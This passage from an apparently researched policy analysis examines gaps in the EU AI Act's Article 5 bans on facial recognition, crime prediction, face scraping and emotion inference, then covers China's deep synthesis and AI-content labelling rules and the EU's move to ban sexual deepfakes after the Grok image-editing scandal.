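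A second dispute concerns the word "criminal". The Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, and Hungary classes attendance at a banned march as an infraction. EDRi replies that Hungarian data protection law treats infraction cases as law enforcement, and that European courts consider the nature and severity of a penalty as well as its label. Its best point is that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to one year in prison. Police who scan a march for its organisers must also scan everyone else there, and the one-year maximum is far below the four-year threshold in the Act's exceptions.

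Both arguments matter only if police run face searches during the march. If they uploaded their stills the next morning, point (h) would not apply. Point (h) also forbids only use, so even a law that encourages live identification may not breach it until someone carries it out. Campaign groups nevertheless asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Hungary over the amendments, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

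The Budapest Pride march went ahead in June 2025 despite a police ban and drew well over 100,000 people. Police later announced that they would not pursue those who attended. A new government under Péter Magyar took office in May 2026, and police accepted that year's march. Nine days before it, however, the news site HVG reported in *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) that provisions police could use against marchers were still in force. On 13 October parliament removed the restrictions on LGBTQ "propaganda" from the child protection law, and with them the ground on which police could ban a Pride march (Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026)). But the 2025 amendments put the facial recognition power in the law on infractions, so changing the child protection law does not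 by itself repeal it.

### Predicting crime "solely" from a profile

Point (d) bans AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. According to the Act's preamble, people should be judged on what they have done. Its examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

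The Commission says the ban does not cover all crime prediction. It excludes software that forecasts which streets will see burglaries, unless the police add a street's score to the profile of someone who lives there. It also excludes predictions about companies, predictions of administrative offences, and a bank's search for irregular transactions to protect its own money. It does cover a tool that predicts terrorism from age, address and marital status, and one that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

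The Act bans a police force from using AI to score residents for their risk of committing robbery based only on their debts, address and number of children. Having an officer read each score before anyone acts does not make the system legal. The exclusion in point (d) covers AI that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to a criminal activity, so the officer must have facts that do not come from the score. The Commission refers to *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment on air passenger data in which the EU's Court of Justice required the people who reviewed automated matches to rely on objective criteria.

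If police also know that one resident has been trying to buy guns in a dark web chat group, they may use AI to help assess whether he is planning a robbery, and the analysis may include his debts and address. The system is then high-risk instead of prohibited. To stop forces from adding a token fact, the Commission says that anything beyond the profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful", though it sets no minimum weight for the fact in the final score. An old arrest for theft is a harder case because it is verifiable but is weak evidence of a future robbery.

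The law can therefore allow a court to use the same kind of score that it bans police from using on the street. The Commission would let a judge consult a risk tool that considers age group, income and employment when deciding whether to detain a defendant, because the judge already has a serious accusation to assess. Defendants may reasonably object that their income has no more to do with their guilt in court than it does elsewhere.

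Newer technology probably makes the crime-prediction ban easier to avoid. Older tools used a short list of variables, and an inspector could check whether any of them recorded something the person had done. A system built on a large language model can process an entire police file, which will nearly always contain some fact of that sort, and it may be impossible to tell whether that fact or the person's address produced the score. The high-risk duties for such tools, including oversight by trained staff, do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a police force that adds a substantial fact of this kind is subject to neither the ban nor those duties, though data protection law and criminal procedure still apply.

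### "Untargeted" scraping and Clearview AI

Point (e) bans AI tools that create or expand facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately, which the Commission compares to using a vacuum cleaner. Collecting pictures of one criminal, or of a group of trafficking victims, is targeted and so permitted. A company that gathered everyone's face one group at a time would still break the ban, because the result would be the same. The ban applies even if people posted the photographs themselves or the scraper skipped websites that had opted out of scraping.

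The Commission's main example is a company that scrapes faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, converts them into mathematical representations and lets customers search them with a photograph. The Commission does not name the company, but the description fits Clearview AI, the American firm whose database police in Leander searched on behalf of police in Austin.

European regulators acted against Clearview before the AI Act, using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete people's data. France imposed a further €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb accused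 Clearview of ignoring the fines and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers.

Enforcement against Clearview's customers worked better. Sweden's regulator fined the country's police in 2021 for using the service unlawfully, and Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU. The authorities closed the European market to Clearview but did not get Europeans' faces removed from its database, which American police can still search.

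The AI Act does not obviously change that. According to the Commission, untargeted scraping of faces already had no legal basis under the GDPR. The new ban raises the maximum fine from 4 to 7 per cent of turnover and covers firms that sell scraping tools, but a regulator would have the same trouble collecting. The Act may also have a narrower territorial reach than the GDPR. It covers foreign providers that sell in the EU or whose systems' output is used there, according to the text from Osborne Clarke. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. A firm that scraped European faces and sold searches only to Americans might therefore fall outside the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 by early 2026.

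The wording also leaves other ways to build or replace such a database. An operator who finished collecting before February 2025 and has added nothing by AI scraping since is subject only to data protection law. The ban doesn't cover scraping without AI or scraping voices, though a voice can also identify a person. The Commission also exempts collections of faces used to train or test AI models, as long as the people in them are not identified.

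Searching on demand could make a stored face database unnecessary. The Commission treats a tool that takes one person's photograph and looks for the same face across the internet as targeted, and doubts that its results form a "database". Clearview needed a stored collection because nobody could search billions of web pages anew for every query. If AI agents become able to do enough of that searching cheaply, a user could put a name to a stranger's face without anyone building the kind of database that point (e) forbids.

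## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work and school

Two of the bans in Article 5 limit what software may infer about people. Point (f) covers emotions at work and in education, and point (g) covers traits such as race, political opinion or trade union membership. The European Commission reads both bans as depending on the kind of data a system uses. Under this reading, an employer may not use software to infer from a worker's face that she is unhappy, but neither ban stops the employer from using software to infer the same thing from her emails, which language models have made much easier to do.

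### What the two bans cover

The Commission interprets "workplace" to include cars, shop floors and virtual spaces, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. "Education institutions" include schools and vocational training, and the ban also covers their admissions tests. A language-learning app that reads a learner's mood is lawful if she chose it but not if her school requires it. Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk rather than banning it, so a supermarket may scan customers' faces for signs of a coming robbery but may not scan its cashiers' faces to see whether they are happy.

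The ban has two exceptions, for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission interprets both narrowly. Medical use means therapy with a certified medical device, or help for people with particular needs, such as autistic employees, but not monitoring staff for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the readings to judge their performance. Systems that detect pain or fatigue need no exception, because the Act counts these as physical states, not emotions.

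Point (f) forbids AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in the two settings, without mentioning biometric data. The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data by applying the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", which identifies or infers emotions or intentions from such data. Point (f) does not use that term, but the Commission applies the definition so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The preamble supports this reading, since it links the harm to inferences from biometric data. A court that looked only at the words of the article could still decide that the ban covers emotions inferred from written messages.

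The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes other difficulties with the borrowed definition. The definition includes "intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. Software that analyses video meetings for signs that an employee plans to resign might therefore be lawful, although the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. The preamble also says that "biometric data" should be read in the light of the GDPR, where the term covers only data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software can classify a face as angry without being able to identify the person. If the courts adopted the GDPR's meaning, many camera and voice systems would fall outside the ban, along with text-based systems.

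Point (g) explicitly refers to biometric data. It forbids companies to guess social media users' politics from the photographs they upload, or their religion from their faces or tattoos. It does not cover guesses based on clothes, accessories such as crosses, or social media activity. The Commission also allows developers to label lawfully acquired images by ethnic group, for instance to check that a recruitment tool does not disadvantage any group.

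### The evidence against reading emotions

The drafters based the ban on unequal power at work and school and on the software's poor reliability. On reliability, the Commission cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who examined research on facial movements. They concluded that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and that a scowl may not mean anger.

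Voices raise a similar problem. Developers usually train emotion software on recordings that listeners have labelled, so it learns how speakers sound to others. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether such software also matches what speakers say they feel. They trained a model on the sound of podcast speech and ran it on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the model's ratings of how calm or excited the speakers were scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. The listeners' ratings did not agree with the speakers' either.

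The voice model scored 0.26 against the speakers' own ratings of whether the feeling was positive or negative. The two models trained on transcripts scored 0.32 and 0.31, and a general-purpose language model with no special training scored 0.34. None of these scores is good, but the words alone were at least as useful as the sound. The language model reached 0.8 on the passages that mattered most to the speaker. However, the researchers had used the same model to pick out those passages and checked only a tenth of its choices by hand for obvious errors.

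### Inferring mood from what people write

Language models also make many mistakes when labelling the emotions in written posts, although they do better than people. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each one expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The models, all released by 2024, scored 0.40 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed emotions and wrongly added ones. Readers of the same age group, sex and race as the person who wrote the post scored 0.32, and other readers 0.28.

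People reveal more when they write about themselves at length. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, used the first week of conversations that 3,953 people had with Ash, a therapy app. Each user had filled in a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, before starting. They trained a language model to estimate the score from the conversations alone and tested it on 422 users excluded from training. Its estimates were off by four points on average and correlated at 0.67 with the questionnaire scores. It flagged 92 per cent of the users who scored above the usual threshold for depression, but also 36 per cent of those below it.

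All the researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, and their subjects had come to the app for help. More than four in five scored above the threshold, so training biased the model toward predicting depression, and it correctly classified only one of 29 users with minimal symptoms. It would probably raise many false alarms in an ordinary office, where people also write less about how they feel. The risk of discrimination described in the preamble applies to text as well. Tieleman and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook posts in which a model's depression estimates correlated at 0.39 with white users' questionnaire scores but at only 0.13 with Black users' scores.

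The study closest to a workplace relies less on words. *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) looked for burnout among 68 programmers on GitHub, a website where people develop software together. Ten of them had publicly said that they had burned out. The system combined 14 signals, including flat or negative language, and compared each person with their own past behavior. It gave the most weight to working at unusual hours and contributing less code than before. The system flagged eight of the ten in the two years before their announcements, along with 11 of 46 programmers who had neither announced a burnout nor sharply cut their output. Some of the 11 may have been burned out without saying so.

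If those rates held in a firm of 1,000 people, 50 of them burned out, the system would flag about 40 of the 50 and about 230 of the others. Sanko and colleagues intend a flag only to prompt someone to consider a rest, and warn against using it to evaluate people, but an employer could ignore the warning. The Commission says detecting burnout at work remains prohibited, but this system uses no biometric data. Work schedules are a kind of behaviour, but the Commission describes behavioural biometrics as movements, gestures and motor skills, which would not include when someone submits code.

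Point (g) has the same gap. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two language models on posts from Reddit and the debating site Debate.org. Both reliably identified the writers' political alignment, even from discussions that were not explicitly political. An employer could similarly use a language model to search staff messages for union sympathisers without breaching point (g), although the GDPR restricts the processing of data that reveal union membership.

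### A call-centre worker

Suppose a call centre wants a daily frustration score for a worker who answers customers by phone and chat. It could get the score from four sources.

| Source | What the software does | Does point (f) apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | Reads frowns and posture as frustration | Yes | Facial expressions and posture are biometric data |
| Voice | Reads pitch and loudness as frustration | Yes | Characteristics of a voice are biometric data |
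| Typing rhythm | Reads speed and pauses between keys as frustration | Yes | The Commission counts the way a person types as behavioural biometric data |
| Chat text | Reads the messages she sends as frustrated | No, on the Commission's reading | The content of a message is not biometric data |

The ban therefore covers the pauses in her typing but not the message in which she tells a colleague that she can't face another shift. A score that combined all four sources would be unlawful because it would rest partly on biometric data. *Emotive Architectures* (2026) describes a prototype of that kind, in which one language model processes a worker's spoken remarks, webcam cues such as gaze and posture, and optionally her browser activity, then adjusts the lighting and sound around her. A vendor could make such a product lawful by removing the webcam and using only what she writes. According to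 UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, an article for companies that buy communications software, text-only analysis of support tickets and chat logs is outside the ban.

The call centre may also be able to avoid the ban by having software transcribe each call, discarding the recording and sending the transcript to a language model. The guidelines do not discuss transcripts, but the Commission's reasoning about text would seem to apply, because a transcript contains the speaker's words without their pitch or loudness. El-Tawil and colleagues' results suggest that the employer would lose little accuracy in detecting positive and negative feeling.

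The employer could also try to avoid the ban by renaming the score. Calling anger an attitude would not work, because the Commission has said that an "angry attitude" counts as an emotion. But software that reports a worker as tired instead of frustrated nominally measures a physical state, which the ban does not cover. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that signs of fatigue are easy to mistake for signs of emotion.

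Point (f) does not mention training, but the Commission allows a call centre to analyse a worker's voice for her own training, provided that the human resources department never sees the results and they cannot affect her promotion or assessment. The call centre may also analyse customers' voices, for example to help staff cope with angry callers.

### Whether to extend the ban to text

A ban on all emotional inference from text at work would cover much ordinary software. A language model has to judge tone to help someone soften an angry email or to move a distressed customer up the queue. It may also infer a mood that nobody asked about. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot to edit a sick-leave note to her manager and mentions that she can still send a client some work that night. A tool built to reveal such inferences reports that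 she may feel under pressure to work while ill. If that counted as prohibited inference, few office assistants would be lawful. Renaming the banned technology would not help, because people often use "sentiment analysis" and "emotion recognition" interchangeably, as the American privacy group EPIC told the Dutch regulator.

There is also a case for treating faces and words differently, because people choose what they write more deliberately than they choose their expressions. A camera therefore arguably captures something a worker never meant to share. That argument is weaker for messages she wrote to a colleague, and weaker still for a system that relies mainly on her hours and output.

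Drafters could avoid most of the overreach by banning a use instead of a technique. They could forbid employers to assess individual workers by their inferred emotional state, whatever data the inference is based on, without restricting email assistants. The Commission's condition for voice training already works much like this. So does a 2024 EU directive on platform work, which protects couriers, drivers and others who get jobs through an app. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. Member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive would not help most call-centre staff, because they do not work through such a platform.

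Defenders of the narrower ban reply that other laws already protect workers' messages. The GDPR covers emails and chat logs as well as faces. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, and stressed that employees' subordinate position required separate consideration. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. Another regulator could therefore apply the same reasoning to text. The AI Act also lets member states and collective agreements give workers stronger protection, and the Commission notes that employers must consult staff before introducing such technology.

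These protections are substantial, but they are standards, so a regulator usually weighs the two sides' interests only after monitoring has begun, and the outcome may differ between countries. The Act's high-risk rules for AI used to monitor and evaluate workers should apply to some text-based systems, but not until December 2027.

If language models could reliably infer moods, the drafters' doubts about the science would no longer justify a ban. But their concern about power would become more pressing, because employers would know about feelings that workers had chosen not to disclose.

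### Calls to cover migration

The European Parliament had backed extending the ban to border posts, and the idea came up again when the Commission consulted the public in June and July 2025. According to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), part of its yearly review of the list, several respondents wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration instead of treating it as high-risk. Migration officials interview people from many cultures, and the drafters thought the software was least reliable in that situation.

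The Commission declined to propose the change for now because it lacked empirical evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect fundamental rights, but it marked the subject for further consideration. No such evidence could have existed, because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply, and they still do not. Neither the ban nor the high-risk rules that are supposed to serve in its place currently restrain a border agency that uses emotion recognition.

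If lawmakers added migration to point (f) and changed nothing else, the ban would stop an agency from inferring emotions from an applicant's face or voice during an asylum interview. On the Commission's reading, the agency could still give the transcript to a language model and ask whether the applicant seemed afraid.

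## China's rules on deep synthesis and labelling

Chinese regulators included text in their deep synthesis rules from the start, whereas the EU's ban on inferring emotions, as the European Commission reads it, does not cover written messages. The deep synthesis provisions, which the CAC and two ministries issued on 25 November 2022, list question-and-answer dialogue alongside face swapping and voice cloning. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, about six weeks before the provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. Officials had written the list for deepfakes, but it also covered chatbots. Even so, the CAC had drafted a second set of rules by April 2023.

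### What the provisions forbid

China's first rule on deepfakes dates from 2019. It required prominent labels on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality, and banned using those techniques for fake news, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026). The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) are much wider. Their definition of deep synthesis also covers text and virtual scenes, and the six categories of technique it lists are only examples ("including but not limited to"). In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traces the term "deep synthesis" to Tencent, the company behind WeChat, which promoted it as a less alarming name than "deepfakes".

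The provisions contain three outright bans. Nobody may use deep synthesis services to make or spread information that other laws prohibit, or for illegal activities such as those that endanger national security, "harm the image of the nation" or disturb economic or social order. Providers and users may not use the services to make or spread fake news. Nobody may use technical measures to delete, alter or conceal the labels the provisions require.

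The ban on illegal content repeats, for deep synthesis tools, prohibitions that already apply to anything people publish online, so a new way of generating pictures cannot make it obsolete. It is hardly a bright line, though, because an official has to decide whether a video harms the nation's image. Sheehan counts information control as a central goal of all China's early AI rules, and the provisions also require services to keep to "the correct political direction". A satirical video of a party leader would probably be illegal. This breadth is deliberate, since officials wanted the power to suppress such videos.

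Most of the other duties fall on providers, the companies that offer deep synthesis to the public. They must verify users' real identities, screen users' inputs and the resulting outputs, correct rumours and report illegal content. "Technical supporters", such as a firm that licenses a face-swapping model to someone else's app, must manage their training data and assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices. If a user edits another person's face or voice, both kinds of company must prompt the user to tell that person and get consent, but the provisions don't require them to check that the user has done so. The provisions set no fines and leave penalties to other laws.

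Providers must mark everything their services produce in a way that does not interfere with use, such as with data inside the file. They must add a conspicuous label only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. The label requirement covers chatbots and writing tools that simulate a person, synthetic speech, altered faces and anything else that generates or significantly alters content. Because that list is so open, the requirement depends in practice on whether people might be misled, which is a standard rather than a bright line.

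### Why ChatGPT led to new rules

Sheehan agrees that the provisions technically covered most generative AI. The CAC still found them insufficient, more because of what they required than what they covered. A label helps someone who might mistake a fake video for a real one, but it does much less for someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and gets a false answer, or one the government dislikes. Language models also had far more uses than face-swapping apps. The provisions did have one gap in scope, since they applied only to services provided over the internet and not to generative AI that ran offline.

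The draft that the CAC published in April 2023 required both training data and generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer could have complied, because language models produce false statements and are trained on unchecked text. The final text, issued three months later after an unusually open debate among scholars and companies, dropped this requirement. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, instead require providers to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and training data more truthful, a standard that most could argue they met. The CAC also gave up its plan to assess every service before launch. The final measures require an assessment only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress,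 2023).

Several of the additions suit chatbots better than the older rules did. A provider is responsible as the producer of the content, which matters because a chatbot's user does not write its answers. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it and correct the model, for instance by further training. Developers must use lawfully sourced data, respect intellectual property and take steps against discrimination. Officials can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether or not they run over the internet, so they cover a bank's chatbot for customers but not one that only its staff use.

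On labels, the 2023 measures simply refer back to the deep synthesis provisions, which remain in force. In April 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by Xie, Ren and Zhou of the law firm Han Kun, still listed text generation among the techniques the provisions cover. Sheehan describes this approach as iterative. When regulators find gaps in a rule, they issue another to fill them, and accept that companies will have trouble keeping track.

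### Visible and hidden marks

The labelling rule did not stop a series of videos in which a cloned voice of Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, complained about traffic jams and holiday schedules and swore at people. The videos drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The deep synthesis provisions required a "conspicuous" label without specifying what it should look like, and made the company that generated the content responsible for nearly all the labelling. Under separate rules on recommendation algorithms, platforms such as Douyin, where people watch the videos, had only a general duty to label synthetic content they came across.

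The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, define synthetic content as any information generated or synthesised with AI, without listing techniques. However, the duty to add a visible label still depends on the 2022 list of services. A mandatory national standard issued with the measures sets the details, including the size of watermarks. According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), a visible or audible label can be the letters "AI", a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal. A hidden mark in the file's metadata records the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item.

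Users must declare AI content when they publish it, and platforms must now check the metadata of what users upload. If the metadata contains the hidden mark, the platform tells viewers that the item is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user has declared the use of AI, the platform tells viewers that the item may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the item as suspected AI-generated content. Rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, repeat the providers' duty to label, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

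Companies complied, at least where they controlled the output. When the measures took effect, Zhipu AI added an "AI-generated" notice to its Qingyan chatbot and a disclaimer to any text users copied from it, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025). Users can easily delete that disclaimer, and plain text pasted into a message has no metadata to identify it as AI-generated.

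The regulators also rewrote the ban on removing labels. The 2022 version has no test of intent, so it could apply to a teacher who edits the watermark out of a picture to tidy up a slide. The 2025 version limits the ban to "malicious" removal but extends it to forging labels and to supplying tools or services for malicious removal. It therefore covers sellers of watermark removers, although they can argue that customers use the software to clean up their own photographs.

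### How a video loses its labels

Suppose a man in Shanghai wants to pass off an AI video of a collapsing bridge as phone footage. He could use Dreamina, a ByteDance service that puts a visible watermark on videos made by free users but not paying subscribers. Buying the version without a watermark is lawful. The 2025 measures let a provider omit the visible label at a user's request if it tells the user that he must label the content himself and keeps a log for at least six months.

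The hidden mark is still in the file, so he re-exports the video through editing software, which can erase the mark, and uploads the result without declaring that it is AI-generated. He has broken the ban on removing marks, the duty to declare and probably the ban on fake news. The platform has a file with no mark or declaration, so it can label the video only if its software or a reviewer detects something odd. Police could still look for him in the provider's log, but the metadata identifying the provider is gone.

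OCPL found free programs on GitHub and paid services on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, that remove visible watermarks. Some AI companies also offer tools that remove their own watermarks. Taking a screenshot is enough to remove an image's metadata. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. For videos made that way, the only remaining safeguard is the user's duty to declare that they are AI-generated.

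Platforms are supposed to detect AI-generated content that reaches them without a label. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on images made entirely by AI but 55 per cent when AI had altered only part of a real photograph. Detectors can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a model they were not trained on, so they will need constant retraining as new generators appear. Neither the measures nor the national standard sets a minimum detection rate. The duty to mark an item as suspected begins only once the platform has detected something, so a platform with a poor detector labels fewer items and arguably breaks no rule.

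A platform that tries harder to detect AI content will wrongly label more human work. Rednote, a social media app, receives over 9 million posts a day, so a detector that misjudged 1 per cent of human-made posts could mislabel up to 90,000 of them daily. Users of Rednote and Weibo already complain that platforms have flagged text they wrote themselves. Some digital artists now livestream their drawing to prove they did it by hand. OCPL suspects that these mistakes also push honest users towards tools that remove marks.

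### What the enforcement figures count

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how much AI content on Chinese platforms carries a label. The available numbers are mostly official or company tallies of removals and penalties.

| Who produced the figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAC, cited by OCPL | Two months of an earlier campaign | 960,000 items of problematic content, including but not limited to unlabelled AI content |
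| CAC, reported by Xinhua | A campaign against AI misuse, up to 2 September 2026 | 5.61 million items removed, action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps |
| Rednote, cited by OCPL | January to April 2026 | Over 1 million cases, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI |

Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets of the largest campaign as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms children. Many of the 5.61 million items would therefore be illegal even if correctly labelled. The rise from 960,000 does not establish a trend, because the campaigns differed in length and scope. Even the larger total equals only about 4 per cent of the more than 130 million videos that people in China upload each day.

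Rednote's numbers are a little more useful because OCPL also reports how much people post there. At 9 million posts a day, 150,000 fakes in four months is roughly one post in 7,000. Either AI fakes are rare on Rednote or its reviewers miss most of them. Two spot checks favour the second explanation, at least for labels. In February 2026 a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. In early June, after another campaign had begun, OCPL's Zilan Qian found many more there and on WeChat. Neither counted the labelled videos, so the checks show that unlabelled AI videos are easy to find but not what share of AI videos lack labels.

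Rednote may also try harder than most platforms to find accounts run by AI, because it promotes itself as a place for contact between real people and such accounts threaten that. A platform that earns its money from traffic volume has less reason to look for them. OCPL thinks regulators tolerate a good deal of non-compliance and use recurring campaigns to limit it.

The Ministry of Public Security pursues the people who make the fakes, while the CAC concentrates on companies. On 24 November 2026 the ministry published ten cases of AI-made rumours from that year. In one, a user surnamed Ma posted a fake video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking apart as people ran in panic. Police took criminal measures against him, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). Another user posted AI pictures of himself in police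 uniform to attract followers. These cases show that police enforce the ban on fake news, but the ministry chose them for publicity, so they don't show how many offenders go unpunished.

Police also probably do not need the deep synthesis provisions for this work. In August the ministry had released 14 cases of rumours about businesses, several involving AI. In one, a man in Yangzhou made nearly the opposite claim to Ma's, telling people that a company's genuine video of a car drifting was an AI fake. He also invented an accident in which a self-driving vehicle hit a street cleaner (Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026)). As far as Xinhua's report shows, he used no AI, so the ban on making fake news with deep synthesis did not apply to him. Police still treated him much like the others, because China punishes rumours however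 people produce them.

### Draft rules on digital humans

On 3 April 2026 the CAC published draft measures on "digital virtual humans", such as the artificial presenters who sell goods on livestreams. Consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. In August, Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, was still urging the government to put the measures into effect quickly, in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026). The CAC does not appear to have issued a final text since then.

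The draft depends even less on any particular technique. It defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour or personality. The definition applies whether the figure is made with AI or ordinary computer graphics, and whether software or a live performer controls it. A cartoon-style presenter that copies an actor's movements could therefore count even if no generative model is involved. The draft also divides responsibility among technical supporters, service providers, users and the platforms that spread the content. Chen sums up its approach as making whoever actually controls the figure ultimately responsible. An article on Mondaq warns that brands that hire an avatar for advertising may therefore have duties too.

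The draft forbids anyone to build a digital human from a particular person's face, voice or similar information without that person's consent. The 2022 provisions only require companies to remind users to ask for consent. But the new ban would probably not have covered the Lei Jun videos if they copied only his voice, because the draft defines a digital human as having a simulated human appearance.

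## Bans on sexual deepfakes in the EU and US states

China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis at least require companies to prompt users to get consent before editing another person's face. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, had no equivalent and dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring people to label them. A label does little for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, since the picture humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. An app called DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, had already become notorious in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. By 2026 people had downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times, according to Euronews.

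### Grok's picture editing

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X released a picture-editing feature for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. Users needed no special app, and the woman's own followers could see the result.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 images. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Neither figure measures what the EU later banned, because nobody can tell from a finished picture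 whether the person in it agreed. The campaign group also counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as nudes.

X announced restrictions in January 2026, but they did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss lists formal investigations by the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators.

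European regulators therefore had some law to work with, but Seck and Maier (2026), of the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, describe its gaps in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it, and requires the largest ones to assess the risks of new features before release. These duties cover Grok inside X, but not a separate undressing app whose users save the pictures to their phones. From 2027 an EU directive on violence against women will require every member state to criminalise making sexual deepfakes, but only if the maker then makes them accessible to the public.

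### From scandal to amendment

Members of the European Parliament called in January for a ban on sexual deepfakes under the AI Act, which raised the question of whether Article 5 already contained one. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had told one of those members, Sergey Lagodinsky, that Article 5 did not contain such a ban.

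The European Commission gave its reasons in May. Points (a) and (b), on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour. An undressing app does not change how its victim behaves, and she may never find out about the picture. The drafters had imagined a system that harms the person whose behaviour it distorts, but a deepfake tool does what its user wants and harms someone else.

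Lawmakers could fill the gap quickly because a suitable bill was already before them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone and simplify parts of the Act. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each added a ban on sexual deepfakes, which the proposal had lacked. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews that people saw a "lacuna in the law" and the Omnibus as an opportunity to address it. The negotiators also had a deadline, because the high-risk rules they wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

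They reached a deal on 7 May, little more than four months after Grok's feature appeared. Thirteen days later, the Commission published its yearly review of Article 5, which had been due in August 2025, and noted a "potential regulatory gap". The review relied on incidents reported up to May 2025, so sexual deepfakes were a visible problem well before Grok, but it took the scandal for lawmakers to address them in a bill.

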